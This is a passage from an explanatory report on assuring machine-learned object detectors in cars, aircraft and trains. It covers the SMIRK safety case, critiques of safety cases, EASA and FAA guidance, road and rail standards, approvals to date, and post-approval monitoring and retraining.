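Borg and colleagues found that the simulator's empty roads made false detections hard to study. Objects appear in the simulator only if someone adds them, whereas a real road has bins, signposts and advertisements showing people. The team had to add cylinders to the training images before the detector could tell people from simple shapes.

The anomaly detector took several attempts. When applied to the whole image, it detected nightfall or heavy fog but missed strange objects, because the background dominated the comparison. Limiting it to the contents of the bounding box worked better, but it was still so unreliable at close range that it was switched off within 10 metres.

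The team also had trouble agreeing on what its metrics meant. A box that overlaps the true one by less than half counts as a false detection, even though braking for the pedestrian inside it would be correct. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training on such definitions. They also simplified the score that YOLOv5 uses to choose the best model, because the default gives 90% of the weight to how tightly the boxes fit.

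The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project largely removed the record of who had done what. This is understandable for a research demonstrator, but an assessor of a real system needs to know who is responsible for each piece of evidence.

SMIRK shows that a team can complete the whole safety argument, and that publishing it lets outsiders find mistakes, but it provides very little evidence about real roads. The verification images come from only three human figures in 1,848 scripted walks, and every figure has the same radar signature. If each figure counts as one independent sample of pedestrians, three successes are compatible with failure on up to 63% of other people. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, and expect that the data and deployment stages would change most if it were adapted for that use.

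### Do safety cases work?

The best-known objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and recommended looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

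Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on risk. Giving verification to a separate team also helps, although the SMIRK project did this and still reported a pass against the wrong limit. A reviewer whose job was to find a reason to refuse approval would probably have done better.

If the safety case for one network on an empty road needs 34 documents, the case for a driverless city taxi could need thousands, and few people will read them all. Templates save work and make omissions easier to notice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

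Critics also rightly point out that a diagram of claims looks equally complete whether the evidence is strong or weak. But the older alternative, a fixed list of objectives like the one in DO-178C, is not yet finished for demanding uses of learned components. A safety case at least requires developers to state which claim each test supports, though it is worth much less if no hostile reader has been able to check it.

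### Aviation: learning assurance and draft rules

EASA's approach to learned components is called learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA's early guidance replaced the traditional V-shaped development process with a W-shaped one. In the V, engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests at each level. The W adds a second V for the learned part:

1. Engineers set requirements for the data and the model, collect the data and train the network.
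2. They verify the trained network on the development computers.
3. They convert it for the flight hardware.
4. They verify the converted version there and integrate it into the aircraft system.
5. Finally, they independently check the data and the learning process, then test the whole against its requirements.

The middle peak of the W is the check before the detector is converted to run on the flight computer. Suppose the detector misses 9% of aircraft on the development computers and 14% of the same aircraft on the flight computer. The conversion caused the extra misses, so collecting more training images to fix them would waste money.

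The W-shaped process covers much the same work as AMLAS. The main difference is that AMLAS produces an argument, while the W-shaped process produces evidence that a list of objectives has been met. The list grows with the assurance level.

None of EASA's general AI rules is final. On 10 November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the notice responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Ryan reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the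 second proposal, but it had not been published by September 2026.

Guidance for advanced automation is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with a remote human or none. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI. Comments were due by 12 August. Even a final version would be guidance rather than regulation.

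EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product when the normal rules don't cover a new feature. This lets projects proceed now, but each applicant has to negotiate more of the details.

According to EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, the detailed process standard (ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States) was still under development. Until EUROCAE and SAE publish it, applicants can use ideas from the drafts but can't cite a finished standard.

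The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls for working within existing aviation rules and starting with low-risk uses. It also separates learned AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. All the detectors in the certification projects described here are learned AI, which is much easier to assess. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, both the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance.

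### Roads and railways

More standards have been completed for cars, but they leave developers to set most of the numbers. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The Tempe crash is an example, since the sensors reported no failure and the software ran as programmed.

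As Borg and colleagues describe it, the ISO 21448 process starts with a list of known dangerous situations. Engineers test each one and change the design if the remaining risk is too high. They then search for unlisted dangerous situations and add any they find to the list. They stop when they judge that the chance of meeting further unknown dangers is small enough, which is the hardest judgement in the process when the sensor is a camera.

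ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. According to the scope text from BSI, the British standards body, it describes safety properties that developers can use to support a claim of acceptable risk. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

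UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a full safety case for self-driving vehicles. It lists many topics that the case must address, and developers must justify leaving any out. It sets no maximum crash rate or miss probability, so a company could comply and still choose a weak safety objective, though it would have to defend that choice to an assessor.

A United Nations working group has drafted a global technical regulation for automated driving. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and in-service reporting. The group amended and approved it, according to the official listing for CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a comment on AI wording from the associations of suppliers and carmakers. Adoption requires a separate vote by the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations.

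The US emergency-braking rule regulates only what the car does. As issued in 2024, it gives manufacturers until September 2029 to make nearly all new cars and light trucks comply. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and pedestrian dummies at up to about 40 mph, including in darkness. It must also drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

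Such tests are clear and hard to dispute, and they check the whole chain from camera to brakes. But they use a few standard dummies in a few standard situations, so they have the same weakness as SMIRK's three figures. A detector could pass every run and still miss people in wheelchairs. The tests are best used as a minimum that a system must meet regardless of its safety case.

European railways already require safety cases for signalling systems under the standard EN 50129. EU rules allow three ways to justify a significant change: following accepted codes of practice, comparing it with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No accepted code of practice is likely to cover a new learned obstacle detector. The six-camera freight-train assessment is an explicit risk estimate, but its assumption of independence is doubtful. Measuring the performance of human train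 drivers is a step toward the comparison route, which currently seems more promising.

### What authorities have approved

Learned perception is much further along on roads than in the air, even for functions that act without asking anyone.

| Function | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PilotEye traffic detection | The pilot, after an alert | Still in certification in October 2025 |
| Emergency braking in cars | The car brakes, but the driver remains responsible | Approved with the vehicle in Europe, certified by the manufacturer itself in the US |
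| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | The car drives in motorway traffic jams until it asks the driver to take over | German approval in December 2021 |
| Waymo's taxis | The car, with no driver | State permits; California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 |

The road approvals cover a vehicle or a service and do not certify that a particular network meets a given miss probability. This makes them poor precedents for aviation, where the regulator examines how the applicant developed each component.

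PilotEye would be the first real test of that approach for learned detection. AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of the year. In October, AOPA still described certification as in progress, and no approval seems to have followed. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that a runway-overrun warning might be certified before traffic detection.

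PilotEye and its helicopter version are intended to meet DAL C, a stricter level than D, the only level at which Dmitriev and colleagues could satisfy the software objectives for a network. Flying time alone can't provide enough evidence. Hughes reported that Daedalean had collected about 500 hours of flight video, but 500 hours without a failure would show only that failures occur less than about once in 170 hours. According to Aerospace Testing International, PilotEye detects a Cessna 172 at 3.2 kilometres. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, that gives 32 seconds of warning, enough for the climb in the earlier example if detection is reliable at that range.

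Canadian UAVs (2026) announced that Canada's regulator had accepted its compliance evidence for a ground-based detect-and-avoid radar. Drone operators can now cite that evidence in their own applications, which is a sensible way to avoid repeating work. The announcement mentions computer-vision techniques but does not specify whether they include a trained network, so the accepted evidence may not cover learned perception.

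### From advice to action

A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities explains how the agency classifies AI by the human's role. At Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it can take automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. (The car industry's levels are different. SMIRK is Level 1 on the carmakers' scale although it applies the brakes by itself.)

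PilotEye is a Level 1 system, and its makers plan to connect it to an autopilot later. An approval for advising a pilot would not cover that use. Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent aircraft once in ten flight hours, and a pilot who looks out recognises 99% of these reports as false. The aircraft then manoeuvres unnecessarily about once in 1,000 hours. With the same detector, an autopilot that responds to every report would manoeuvre unnecessarily once in ten hours.

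Errors also become more severe without a pilot. In the assessment by Cima and colleagues, for example, misleading traffic information became catastrophic. The developer would have to meet a higher assurance level and show that some other check replaces the pilot's visual check. Hughes reported that Daedalean didn't expect a Level 3 system for electric vertical take-off aircraft to be ready for certification until 2028.

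### Monitoring and retraining after approval

A safety case depends on assumptions that can become false in service. Paterson and colleagues therefore call for run-time monitors and for offline monitoring to detect wider changes that make the requirements unsuitable. When AMLAS users deployed software for diagnosing prostate cancer, they discovered that it could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis.

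UL 4600 requires indicators tied to claims in the safety case. If the case assumes that a car meets a person on an unlit road once in 1,000 miles, the operator should count such encounters. A rate of once in 200 miles would mean the case understates this part of the risk fivefold, even if no one has been hurt. EASA's paper likewise suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data.

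Retraining is harder to assure because it can change the network's behaviour on any input. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update, but many changes should also require revisiting earlier stages.

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New weights, with the same requirements and data | Learning |
| New camera or lens | Data |
| Different braking or avoidance logic | Scoping, because the detector may need different limits |
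| Winter operation added | Scoping, because the ODD has changed |

A better average score isn't enough to approve a new version of a detector. Suppose the old version missed 1,000 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 950. The new version might have fixed 350 of the old misses and introduced 300 new ones. If most of the new misses are children near the car, the update is more dangerous despite the better score. Engineers should compare the two versions image by image and explain any group of new misses.

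Developers can't reuse verification images once they have studied the failures, so the safest solution is to collect a new set for every release, but this is expensive. By Pai's calculation, ten releases would take about 264,000 independent images. A cheaper option is for an independent tester to keep the images secret and report only whether each version passes. Developers would learn so little about the images from ten such results that, by the same formula, a single set of about 50,500 could support all ten releases. They would have to find the cause of each failure using their own data.
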